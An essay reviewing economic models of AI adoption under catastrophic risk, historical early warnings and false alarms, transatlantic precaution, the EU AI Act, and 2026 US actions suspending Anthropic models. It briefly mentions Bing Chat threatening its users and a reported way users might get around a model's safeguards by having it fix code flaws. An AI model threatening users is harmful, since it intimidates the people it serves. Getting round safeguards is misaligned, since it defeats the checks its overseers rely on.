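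A sector should adopt the new technology when this year's gain exceeds the expected loss from being unable to switch back after a disaster. Sectors where a disaster would do little damage should therefore adopt it first. The others should wait until μ has fallen and the new technology's advantage over the old one has grown. Acemoglu and Lensman assumed that half of the sectors using the technology would be unable to switch back, and that a disaster would cost each sector between one and five times its output. If the new technology grew at 2.6 percent a year and the old one at 2 percent, the best plan took about 40 years to reach full adoption.

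Raising the new technology's growth rate to 3.8 percent lengthened the best adoption plan to almost 60 years. This is because a more capable technology does more damage in a disaster, and because faster growth makes the distant future more valuable relative to the present, so a short delay matters less. The result depends on large damages. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the benefits, faster growth makes earlier adoption better.

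Companies in the model adopt the technology too quickly because they don't pay for all the harm they might cause. A government could tax its use in each sector at the expected cost of the harm that companies there don't pay for. If the government doesn't know enough to set a separate tax for each sector, it could ban the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk looks low enough, and allow it in the others.

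To Casado, "wait and learn" means delaying rules, but to Acemoglu and Lensman it means delaying the adoption of AI. The theory of option value doesn't determine who is right, because it only justifies delaying whichever step is harder to undo. Acemoglu and Lensman assumed that adopting AI was the irreversible step. If they had assumed that AI was easy to withdraw and laws were permanent, the same reasoning could have supported delaying the laws.

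The results also depend on numbers that nobody knows. Acemoglu and Lensman based their 20 percent chance of disaster on a survey of AI researchers. The median estimate of existential risk in the survey was about 10 percent, and they doubled it to include lesser disasters. *Dark Speculation* (2025) points out that a regulator using the model would need to estimate the damage in advance, and asks what would happen if that estimate were far too high. A government could then hold back a useful technology for decades.

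The model also fits frontier AI imperfectly. It assumes that sectors such as health care and banking adopt AI one at a time, and that AI does damage only in the sectors that use it. If a terrorist used AI to make a virus, people would die in every sector, including those that had never used AI.

### When using AI produces the information

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns at the same speed however much it uses the new technology. They say this keeps the model simple and is not unreasonable, since people can recognise many kinds of misuse before a technology is widespread. But they admit that early adoption might help society learn.

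Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes that the main assumption. In his model, people can discover whether AI is harmful only by using it, and wider use makes harm easier to detect. Suppose AI brings benefits of 10 a year, and there is a 30 percent chance that it also does damage of 40 a year. The expected damage is 12 a year, so the expected loss in the first year is 2. But if everyone uses AI for that year, the government will know whether it is harmful. It can then keep AI only if it is harmless, which gives a 70 percent chance of gaining 10 in the second year. Ignoring interest, the expected gain over the two years is 5, so the government should allow AI despite the expected loss in the first year.

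That changes if the government cannot withdraw AI. It would then lose an average of 2 each year, and learning the truth would not help. Gans describes how the two kinds of learning change early adoption relative to a world in which nobody learns anything. Here, an optimist is a government that expects AI's benefits to exceed its harms, and a pessimist is one that expects the reverse.

| | AI is easy to withdraw | AI is impossible to withdraw |
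|---|---|---|
| People learn by using it | Adopt faster | Optimists should slow down, pessimists may speed up |
| People learn in the laboratory | No change | Optimists should slow down, pessimists should not change |

Pessimists may speed up in the top right-hand corner because a limited trial could show them that AI is safer than they feared.

Some harms appear only in ordinary use. Gans gives the example of AI in education, which might weaken students' motivation by making assessment harder but could also give them personal tutoring over the longer term. A laboratory test would show neither effect well. Bing Chat's threats to its users are another example, and Microsoft was able to fix the problem after release.

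The case for learning through use is much weaker for catastrophes, which people cannot safely manage by trial and error. Gans is mainly concerned with job losses, misinformation and cybersecurity, which he considers similar to the harms of earlier information technology. His model also implies that an optimist should slow down where AI is impossible to withdraw. This result favors releasing an AI model through a service that the developer controls over publishing its weights.

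### Speed limits and risk ceilings

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models people learning about a technology both by expanding its use and by letting time pass. In the model, expansion is irreversible, and the company gains more from success, or suffers less from failure, than society does.

Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far a company may develop or deploy the technology at each date. The regulator sets the cap where it would choose to stop if it controlled the technology itself, and adjusts the cap as evidence arrives. The company can do what it likes below the cap. They proved that no other policy gives society a better result in the worst case, whatever private information the company has. They also showed that a regulator would have no reason to abandon the policy later.

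The cap works partly because of option value. A company may know something the regulator doesn't. If it stays below the cap even though it would gain more from expansion than society would, it must want to keep the option of stopping, and society should want that even more. Their earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), explains that a regulator can't simply ask the company what it knows, because the people who know most about a technology often disagree with regulators about how far to develop it and so have little incentive to report their beliefs truthfully.

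Koh and Sanguanmoo don't answer the hardest practical questions the theorem leaves open: where the limit should be, who should set it and how to enforce it. They also write that the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models now looks premature, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and building them has taught people a great deal.

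*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) studies what a developer should do with extra time. A regulator promises to keep the risk of losing control of AI to roughly 1 percent a month and to delay progress by no more than 12 months so that a rival does not take the lead. It has to make both promises without knowing how quickly safety research reduces the risk.

Gan's scenario covers the period between AI that can fully automate software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Gan considers a plan in which the developer first puts all its computing power into safety research, then follows its original development schedule a few months late. The developer's computing power quadruples every year, so if it starts a year late, it can keep to that schedule with an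 eighth of its computing power, compared with half at the beginning. It can use the rest for safety.

One version of the plan cuts the chance of catastrophe to 8 percent, even when safety research is barely productive enough for the plan to work. Under that version, customers lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years. If safety research is as productive as Gan's main scenario assumes, the version with the smallest loss to customers needs only 7.5 months of safety work, and they lose 4.1 percent. But if safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as that, no policy can keep both promises.

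These figures rest on the AI Futures Project's judgements rather than measurements, and someone who doubts that the risk is near 75 percent will not accept them as forecasts. The model is more useful for showing that a pause has little value if nobody uses it to learn. Existing AI models remain dangerous during a pause, so slowing development without better safety research can increase the total risk, because the same progress takes longer and people are exposed to the danger for more months.

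### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. In the worked example, such a clause would raise r, the chance that unnecessary rules disappear. The legal scholar Jacob Gersen has argued that temporary laws suit new risks because legislators can act on early evidence and must later reconsider the question.

American experience with expiry dates in laws is mixed. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 set 16 surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. Congress made 14 permanent in 2006 and renewed the other two several times before they lapsed in 2020. Congress let a ten-year ban on some semi-automatic weapons expire in 2004, while researchers still disagreed about whether it had reduced deaths. In both cases the outcome seems to have depended at least as much on politics as on evidence.

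States have used sunset clauses for whole agencies. In 1976 Colorado passed a law under which agencies would close unless legislators renewed them, and about three dozen states soon had similar laws. Many later suspended or repealed them because the reviews took a lot of work and closed few agencies. Texas kept its system and has abolished dozens of agencies. It has a permanent commission and staff to carry out the reviews, which suggests that sunset clauses work better when somebody has the job of gathering evidence before the deadline.

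Temporary laws also keep companies uncertain. A developer may put off building a testing laboratory if it expects the law to lapse, or delay a product if it fears the law will become stricter. The effect can be large. Gans cites a study by Galasso and Luo, which found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35 percent after a possible extension of product liability.

The greater danger is that useful rules lapse. In the worked example with a loss of 10,000, raising r from 0.5 to 1 saves 45 on average. But if the same sunset clause creates a 5 percent chance that the rules lapse when AI is dangerous, it adds about 50 to the average cost, which outweighs the saving. With a loss of 1,000, the chance of a mistaken lapse would have to reach 50 percent to cancel the saving. Sunset clauses are therefore better suited to rules against moderate harms than to the last safeguard against a catastrophe.

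A legislature could let a law's burdensome restrictions expire by default but keep lighter duties such as incident reporting. The reports would give it evidence for deciding whether to renew the restrictions.

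## How often early warnings about technologies proved right

Both sides in the dispute over AI rules argue from history. Casper and colleagues point to tobacco and fossil fuels, where governments acted late, while Casado points to warnings about GPT-2 and election deepfakes that he thinks mostly didn't come true. Examples are easy to find for either view, so their value as evidence depends on how people chose them.

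### Tobacco and fossil fuels

People suspected that cigarettes caused cancer long before anyone could prove it. *Dynamics of combatting market-driven epidemics* dates the suspicion to a 1912 monograph and the proof to 1954, when Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill published a study that followed British doctors. Researchers in the early 1900s lacked rigorous methods for studying disease in large populations, which accounts for much of the 42-year gap.

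The tobacco industry then caused further delay. On 4 January 1954, the Tobacco Industry Research Committee (TIRC), a new body backed by 14 companies and trade associations, ran a full-page advertisement in more than 400 American newspapers. *A Frank Statement To Cigarette Smokers* (1954) stated that "there is no proof that cigarette smoking is one of the causes" of lung cancer, and its sponsors promised to pay for more research.

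In January 1954 the tobacco industry's claim that nobody had proved smoking causes lung cancer was misleading but not absurd, since Doll and Hill did not publish their first results on doctors until June. By 1964 the US Surgeon General's advisers had about 7,000 articles to review and concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. The industry still kept asking for proof. In 1969 someone at the cigarette company Brown & Williamson wrote "Doubt is our product", in a document quoted in SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal*. In a 1972 memo that SourceWatch also quotes, an industry publicist described a "holding strategy" of creating doubt about the health charge while "encouraging objective scientific research as the only way to resolve" it.

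The tobacco industry held off strict regulation for a long time. The first federal rule, in 1966, required only a line on each pack saying that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, companies had lobbied for that line and against stronger warnings, such as the skull and crossbones proposed in South Dakota. In 1998 the largest companies agreed to pay the states an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over 25 years. The settlement also dissolved the successor to the Tobacco Industry Research Committee (TIRC) and two other industry bodies, according to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?*.

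Oil companies also knew more than they told the public. In 1968 researchers working for the American Petroleum Institute, a trade group, warned it that carbon dioxide from fuel could melt ice caps and raise sea levels. They thought the amount in the air could realistically rise 25 percent by 2000. It did rise, but only by about 14 percent. In 1980 a Stanford engineer warned an industry task force that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt". Six months later the institute published a booklet that played down the risk.

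### The ozone layer

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a theory about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators. They argued that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which shields people from ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Nobody had observed any loss of ozone when the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978.

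The case for going further seemed to weaken when the US National Academy of Sciences cut its estimate of the eventual ozone loss from about 16 percent in 1979 to between 2 and 4 percent in 1984. Then in May 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third, which no model had predicted. In September 1987, while scientists were still confirming that chlorine had caused the Antarctic loss, the first governments signed the Montreal Protocol, agreeing to halve their use of the main CFCs. They later strengthened it into a ban.

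Casper and colleagues quote the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, who observe that researchers predicted the damage to the ozone layer before anyone detected it, and that the prediction led people to look for it. Ozone is probably the best precedent for acting on a theory. But Molina and Rowland's theory rested on chemical reactions that other scientists could measure in a laboratory, unlike most theories of how AI might escape human control. Expert estimates were also most reassuring just before the hole appeared, which is a reason to be cautious about relying on the trend in such estimates.

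DuPont, the largest manufacturer of CFCs, made something like an if-then commitment in 1975, when it promised to stop making them if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health by damaging the ozone layer. It opposed regulation for years, but in March 1988, days after an expert panel reported ozone losses over populated parts of the world, it announced that it would phase them out. DuPont was developing substitutes to sell, which must have made the promise easier to keep. Even so, the company took 13 years to act on it, and the main CFCs stay in the air for decades.

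### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, producing recombinant DNA. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists worldwide to postpone certain experiments, such as putting genes from tumour viruses into bacteria related to those in the human gut. They feared the altered bacteria might spread cancer, but acknowledged that they had little data and that the risk was only potential.

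The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975, about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, issued binding guidelines for its grant holders in 1976.

Researchers then tested the fear directly by giving mice bacteria that carried the DNA of a mouse tumour virus. The DNA in this form was far less infectious than the virus itself. The NIH began relaxing its guidelines in 1979 and within a few years had exempted most experiments. By 1982 patients could buy human insulin made by altered bacteria.

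People who want caution about AI often cite Asilomar because scientists acted before any harm occurred and loosened the rules as they learned more. Opponents can cite it as a false alarm, and James Watson later regretted signing the 1974 letter calling for a pause in some experiments. Both descriptions fit, but if the pause was a mistake, it did fairly little damage. It was also easier to organise than a pause in AI would be, because most of the researchers were academics who depended on public grants.

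### The European Environment Agency's late lessons

In 2001 the European Environment Agency published *Late lessons from early warnings*, a history of hazards. Its 14 case studies included asbestos and CFCs, according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*. In each case, somebody had given a warning that proved right and governments had failed to act on it in time. The editors asked industry for examples of precautions that had proved unnecessary, but received none they considered suitable.

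The collection's editors chose its cases with hindsight, starting from known hazards and looking back for the first warning. Such a search nearly always finds one. They did not count the warnings from the same years that came to nothing, so the fourteen true warnings don't show whether half of all warnings were true or only one in a hundred.

Such cases are more useful for learning why governments delay. *More or less precaution?*, a chapter in the European Environment Agency's second volume, attributes delay partly to vested interests, but also to scientists who wait for very strong evidence before accepting that something causes harm. Delay can therefore happen even when everyone acts in good faith.

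### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The European Environment Agency addressed the missing false alarms in the second volume of *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013). In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", and interviewed experts from industry, universities, think tanks and campaign groups. They collected 88 cases that someone had described as needless regulation. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner had reported the same review in a 2007 journal article, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*.

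A case counted as a genuine false alarm only if a regulator had acted against a suspected risk and later science showed with "high confidence", meaning at least 67 percent, that the activity did not pose that risk. The evidence came from international scientific reviews where these existed, then from national reviews, then from journal articles.

| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases | Example |
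|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Nobody regulated it | 11 | The measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism |
| Critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Removing one risk would create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The other three genuine false alarms concerned food irradiation, a 1976 vaccination programme against swine flu, and southern corn leaf blight, a maize disease. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed hazards, and that fear of false alarms is no reason to avoid justified precautions.

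The categories add up to 88 cases, and four is 4.5 percent of that. This is the share of complaints that were upheld. It doesn't measure how often precautionary rules turn out to be mistaken, because the cases are not a sample of such rules. Researchers who compare risk regulation in Europe and America have drawn risks at random from long lists, partly to avoid this problem.

The test also makes false alarms hard to prove. Hansen and Tickner note that the World Health Organization's cancer agency had classified only one substance as probably not causing cancer in people. Unsettled cases therefore accumulate in the second row of the table. Of the 32 cases in which they thought scientists had settled whether the risk was real, four were false alarms. If regulators had acted in all the unsettled cases and half of those risks proved imaginary, there would be 20 false alarms, or 23 percent of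 the whole list.

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, calls the project an excellent idea but objects to how the reviewers decided that a risk was real. He says, among other objections, that they treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values and statistical associations as proven causes. He argues that such criteria could classify even a nonexistent risk as real. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently.

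A count limited to alarms that led to regulation leaves out some harmful false alarms. The false claim that the MMR vaccine caused autism led many British parents to refuse the vaccine, but it is excluded because health agencies kept recommending it. The count also leaves out alarms that proved right, such as the one about the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women.

The search for false alarms may also have missed cases. The NIH's rules on recombinant DNA arguably meet both conditions for a false alarm, yet they are not among the 88 cases examined. Only two of the four genuine false alarms, saccharin and food irradiation, involved fear of a product or technology. In a third, corn blight, the government encouraged farmers to plant extra maize because it expected the disease to return.

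Regulation can also prevent the evidence needed to judge it from accumulating. If a government bans a harmless product, nobody builds up a record of using it safely, so the ban may never look like a mistake. Hansen and Tickner cite estimates that the benefits of food irradiation would exceed its costs by more than two to one, but they also argue that better hygiene might achieve the same thing. It is hard to tell who is right unless irradiation is widely used.

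The benefits of a successful precaution are hard to observe because the harm it prevents never happens. The ozone layer did not collapse, so scientists had to use a computer model to estimate, in 2009, that two-thirds of the ozone would have been gone by 2065 without controls on CFCs.

### Warnings from 1948 to 1971

Allan Mazur, a sociologist at Syracuse University, used a better method. He started with 31 public controversies about technology between 1948 and 1971, from a list Edward Lawless published in 1977. Lawless had chosen them because they were controversial, before anyone knew how many of the warnings would hold up. According to *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of Mazur's book in Resources, 18 of the warnings proved valid and 13 did not.

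Mazur's false-alarm rate of 42 percent is much higher than Hansen and Tickner's 4.5 percent, mainly because the two studies measured different things. Mazur asked whether a warning was true, whether or not a government acted on it. The researchers also disagree about individual cases. Hansen and Tickner took several of their 88 cases, including mercury in fish, from Mazur's book and concluded that some of those risks were real.

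Mazur also looked for signs that could have helped people at the time tell true warnings from false ones. Warnings that came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were right more than twice as often as those from government officials or campaigners. Warnings were also more likely to be true if they appeared when the news was not already full of other health scares. The amount of news coverage a warning received was unrelated to whether it was true.

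By these standards, a laboratory trial deserves more trust than an open letter, even one signed by famous scientists, and most warnings about AI are now made amid many others. But 31 cases are too few to give much confidence in any pattern, and Mazur's rule would have counted against Rachel Carson's warning about the pesticide DDT because she was not working at a research institution when she made it.

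### The swine flu vaccinations of 1976

Precautions can also cause deaths. In January 1976, 12 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of flu, and one of them died. The strain resembled the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, and some scientists believed that severe flu returned every 60 or 70 years. In March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country, and he later said, "I think you ought to gamble on the side of caution."

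The epidemic never came. About 40 million people had received the vaccine by December, when officials suspended the programme because some had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. By then, officials had received reports of 107 cases, including six deaths. Hansen and Tickner put the rate at one case in every 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with less than one in a million among everyone else. That implies 200 to 400 cases among the vaccinated, of which fewer than 40 would have occurred without the vaccine. Federal, state and local agencies spent more than $124 million on the programme, and the federal government paid another $83 million in compensation.

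The programme was a false alarm, but it may still have been a reasonable bet given what was known at the time. The 1968 flu pandemic had killed about 33,000 Americans and cost $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented half of a similar loss, a $135 million programme was worth its price as long as the chance of a pandemic was above about 7 percent.

However, Ford's advisers could have handled the uncertainty better. One member of the government's vaccine committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until signs of a pandemic were clearer. This if-then plan would have avoided nearly all the injuries. Officials rejected it because they thought distribution would be too slow, as it had been in 1957. A small British study had also found that the virus caused only minor symptoms in four of six volunteers and none in the other two.

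### Whether calls for evidence are a delaying tactic

Casper and colleagues describe a "Deny and Delay Playbook" that industries used over tobacco, acid rain, ozone and climate change. To suggest that it is being used again, they print three quotations with the subjects removed and ask readers to guess the source of each. In one, a doctor tells Congress in 1965 that it should not act on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". In another, the physicist Fred Singer writes in 1990 that climate science is "too uncertain to justify drastic action". The third is from the letter that Lofgren and seven colleagues sent to Newsom about SB 1047.

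The quotations sound alike, but anyone who sincerely thought the evidence was weak would sound the same. Each claim should be judged by the evidence available at the time. The doctor was wrong in 1965 because the Surgeon General had reported on smoking a year earlier. Singer had a slightly better case because in 1990 the United Nations' climate panel was certain that emissions would warm the planet, but thought that unequivocal detection of the effect was probably at least a decade away. The letter about SB 1047 should be judged by what people knew about AI in August 2024.

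A company that would lose money under a new rule will probably call the evidence weak whether or not its product is dangerous, so a legislator can learn almost nothing about the danger from its request for proof. The company's financial motive is a good reason to ignore its opinion, but the legislator still needs evidence from somewhere else.

*The science of spin* defines manufactured doubt as deliberately misrepresenting "knowable facts and empirical evidence". By that definition, proving that an AI company manufactures doubt would require showing what it knew. Lawyers eventually showed what the tobacco companies knew by using the companies' own files. Private test results that contradicted an AI company's public statements would be similar evidence, but a lobbyist's letter asking for more research would not.

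The comparison also includes people it doesn't fit, since Lofgren, Narayanan and Kapoor are not AI companies. Casper and colleagues themselves warn against taking a one-dimensional view of those who ask for evidence. Someone could be equally suspicious of researchers whose funding depends on AI being dangerous, and that would settle just as little.

A better way to tell a sincere request for evidence from a stalling tactic is to ask what result would change the person's mind, and whether they are helping anyone to get it. DuPont could answer the first question in 1975. The tobacco companies never named a finding that would lead them to accept regulation, even though they paid for research, so funding research is not enough to show sincerity. Casado hasn't named one for AI either, though that may only mean he hasn't thought it through.

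The California group does not accuse AI companies of the same motives as tobacco and oil companies. From the history of those industries, it concludes only that the companies knew more than the public did, which supports disclosure and outside checks whether or not AI companies are honest. Its choice of history is also selective, because it discusses three cases in which people acted too late and three in which regulation worked (pesticides, building codes and seat belts), but none in which a precaution proved unnecessary.

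### What the cases can say about AI

None of these studies can be used to estimate how likely a warning about AI is to be right. The warnings Mazur studied mostly concerned one product and one kind of harm, such as a chemical that might cause cancer, whereas "AI could cause a catastrophe" covers many products and several different dangers. Also, no historical list can include a correct warning of human extinction.

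The cases are more informative about the consequences of mistakes. Biologists lost relatively little from their caution because they paused briefly and then revised the rules as results came in. Saccharin carried a warning label from 1977 until 2000, long after most scientists had stopped believing that it caused cancer in people. One lesson Hansen and Tickner draw is that governments should build re-evaluation into the original decision, which even a sceptic about AI risk could accept.

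Reassuring results go out of date much sooner for AI models than for any of these other technologies. The laboratory bacteria that worried biologists in 1974 were much the same in 1979, so each safe experiment added to the evidence that the next one would be safe. Cigarettes and CFCs also changed little while scientists studied them. A few good years with AI would therefore give regulators less reason to relax the rules than they had with recombinant DNA.

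## Whether Europe is more precautionary than the United States

The United States has sometimes regulated as a precaution. Its regulators kept thalidomide off the market while Europeans were taking it, and it banned CFCs in most spray cans seven years before scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole. Much of the debate over AI still fits the common stereotype that Americans demand observed harm and Europeans favor precaution. American investors and politicians made the best-known calls to wait, while the European Commission wrote guidelines for applying the precautionary principle in 2000.

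### Vogel's reversal around 1990

David Vogel, a political scientist at Berkeley, thinks Europe replaced the United States as the more precautionary regulator around 1990. *The Politics of Precaution* (2012) compares five decades of rules on health, safety and the environment. Between 1960 and 1990, American rules on matters such as pesticides, car exhaust and new drugs were usually stricter than European ones. After about 1990, the European Union restricted hormones in beef, antibiotics in animal feed and genetically modified crops, and passed a broad law on chemical safety. The United States adopted weaker rules on these subjects or none.

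Vogel summarised his explanation in The Regulatory Review's *The Politics of Precaution* (2012). Europeans became more alarmed about risks than Americans did. Republicans in Congress turned against environmental regulation in the mid-1990s, whereas conservative politicians in Europe often went on supporting it. Critics also persuaded American courts and agencies that many old rules were unnecessary, so they began to demand stricter risk assessments before allowing new ones. European governments tried harder to avoid missing real dangers because they had been embarrassed by such failures, as when British ministers insisted that beef was safe until scientists linked mad cow disease to human deaths in 1996.

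If Vogel is right, the American demand for evidence comes from recent politics and could change again. He also observed that when Congress was deadlocked, states such as California often copied European rules. California and New York have passed laws on frontier models while Congress has not, although California's SB 53 draws more on the state's own failed bill and expert group than on European rules.

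Vogel relies mostly on well-known disputes, and a different list could lead to a different conclusion. In 1999, for example, American regulators told blood banks to turn away people who had spent six months in Britain during the mad cow epidemic, although nobody was then known to have caught the human form of the disease from a transfusion.

### A random sample of 100 risks

Jonathan Wiener, a law professor at Duke University, and several co-authors tried to avoid this problem by choosing risks at random. *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States* (Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues, 2005) tested the idea of a reversal, which Vogel had proposed in earlier articles. The team gathered every published list of risks they could find, merged duplicates, and drew 100 risks at random from the resulting 2,878, which ranged from crime to construction accidents.

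For each year from 1970 to 2004, two researchers independently judged whether Europe or the United States regulated each risk more strictly. They scored a risk +1 if Europe was stricter, −1 if the United States was, and 0 if the two were equally strict or the researchers could not tell. They gave less weight to judgements they were unsure of.

Over the whole period, the average weighted score was 0.04, too close to zero to show any real difference. Europe became slightly stricter relative to the United States after about 1990. Between the first five years and the last five, the weighted average rose by 0.06, equivalent to three of the 100 risks moving from −1 to +1. The unweighted average rose by 0.12, equivalent to six risks.

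| Pattern from 1970 to 2004 | Number of risks |
|---|---|
| Equally strict throughout | 33 |
| Europe became stricter relative to the United States | 21 |
| The United States became stricter relative to Europe | 14 |
| Europe stricter throughout | 11 |
| The United States stricter throughout | 9 |
| Back and forth, or another complicated pattern | 12 |

The method tends to hide differences, because the researchers recorded a tie whenever they lacked information. They found no information on 12 of the 33 risks in the top row. Their scores also depended on judgement. One researcher's weighted scores were on average 0.10 higher than the other's, a bigger gap than the change they were trying to measure. Both still found the same slight shift towards Europe after 1990.

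Wiener and three other editors later published a book of case studies, also called *The Reality of Precaution*. The book, which Fabry and Garbasso (2014) summarised under the same title for a French think tank, describes an "occasional and selective application of precaution to different risks" on both sides of the Atlantic.

Vogel and Wiener may both be right. Hammitt and colleagues weighted every risk equally, so a danger in a minor sport counted as much as one from nuclear power. Europe could have become much more cautious about a few prominent risks, as Vogel says, while its average level of precaution hardly changed. Frontier AI is a prominent risk, so Vogel's cases may be a better guide to it than the average. But the random sample is good evidence against the idea that Europe's and the United States' AI policies follow from a general attitude to risk on either side.

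The study, which compared written rules, also did not measure how strictly officials enforced them or how early each government acted relative to the evidence, both of which matter for AI.

### Europe's rules for the most capable models

The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024. The European Commission's first draft, from 2021, focused on particular uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants. In 2023, after ChatGPT became popular, lawmakers added a category of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". They defined systemic risk to include "actual or reasonably foreseeable" damage to public health, safety or society, so regulators do not have to observe the harm first.

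The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer of such a model must notify the Commission. It can argue in the notification that the model is an exception, but it must supply the evidence. If the Commission is not persuaded, the developer must test the model, assess and reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the risks include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control.

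Developers have had to follow these rules since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Its AI Office can now demand information, examine models, require developers to reduce risks, and have models restricted or recalled. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini law firm alert, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €300 million, whereas California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation.

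The AI Office intends to use these powers sparingly. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical discussions with developers as the "first tool of choice" and says that "in one important way, nothing changes in August". The Office may also lack the staff to do much more. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. A comparison of written rules, like the one by Hammitt and colleagues, would miss weak enforcement.

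### The Digital Omnibus and the ban on nudification apps

Europe has moved more slowly on everyday uses of AI. Duties for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, education and border control, were due to begin on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act’s clock and bans nudification tools* reports that the final version came into force on 27 July 2026. Most of these duties now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI safety components in regulated products start on 2 August 2028.

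PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* explains that lawmakers wanted technical standards ready before companies had to comply. The European Commission gave a more political reason in *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026), presenting the simplification package as part of a plan to make Europe more competitive.

The delay did not affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models. Europe postponed rules against discrimination, a harm of which Lofgren had seen "ample evidence" in 2024, but kept to its timetable for rules against catastrophes that had never happened. A government guided by observed harm would have done the reverse. Lawmakers do not seem to have intended this, since the high-risk rules were hard to apply without the missing standards.

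The same package contains a clear response to observed harm. Early in 2026 people used Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, to make sexualised images of real women without their consent. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) describes the global outrage that followed. Members of the European Parliament proposed banning "nudification" systems in March and agreed on a ban with the member states in May. The ban began to apply on 2 December. Michael McNamara, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators, said in the European Parliament's *AI Act* that the apps "impact real people, overwhelmingly women".

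According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), the ban covers apps made for this purpose, and companies also may not sell an AI system without reasonable measures to stop people from using it to make such images. The ban came less than a year after the Grok scandal, which is quick for European legislation. But the harm was years old, since people had made such images with a Telegram bot before Grok existed. The European Union had already told its members in 2024 to make sharing such images a crime, and Congress made it a federal crime in 2025.

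### How Washington withdrew two models

President Trump returned to office promising to remove restrictions on AI. His administration changed course in 2026, after Anthropic announced in April that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking.

On 2 June Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It told agencies to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency would use the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in this part authorises mandatory licensing.

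Trump had refused to sign a stronger version of the order in May. The lobbying firm BGR notes in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that the draft allowed up to 90 days of access, while some in the industry wanted 14. The final order still has "at least a residual precautionary logic", according to a paper from the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford. It is also close to an if-then commitment, because the government uses a test result to decide which models it wants to see, but the order does not require any safeguard once a model passes the threshold.

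Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department went much further. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model with more safeguards, for general use. The department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model. The order applied even inside the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign employees, so the company switched off both models for everyone. The order was the first known American use of export controls of this kind, according to *AI company Anthropic suspends access to Claude Fable 5*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

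Officials feared that hostile users could get around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details and that officials had described only one such method, and only verbally. As Anthropic understood it, a user could ask Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said the flaws found this way were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, but the government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell who was right.

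Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Some of the government's motives in June may therefore have had little to do with precaution.

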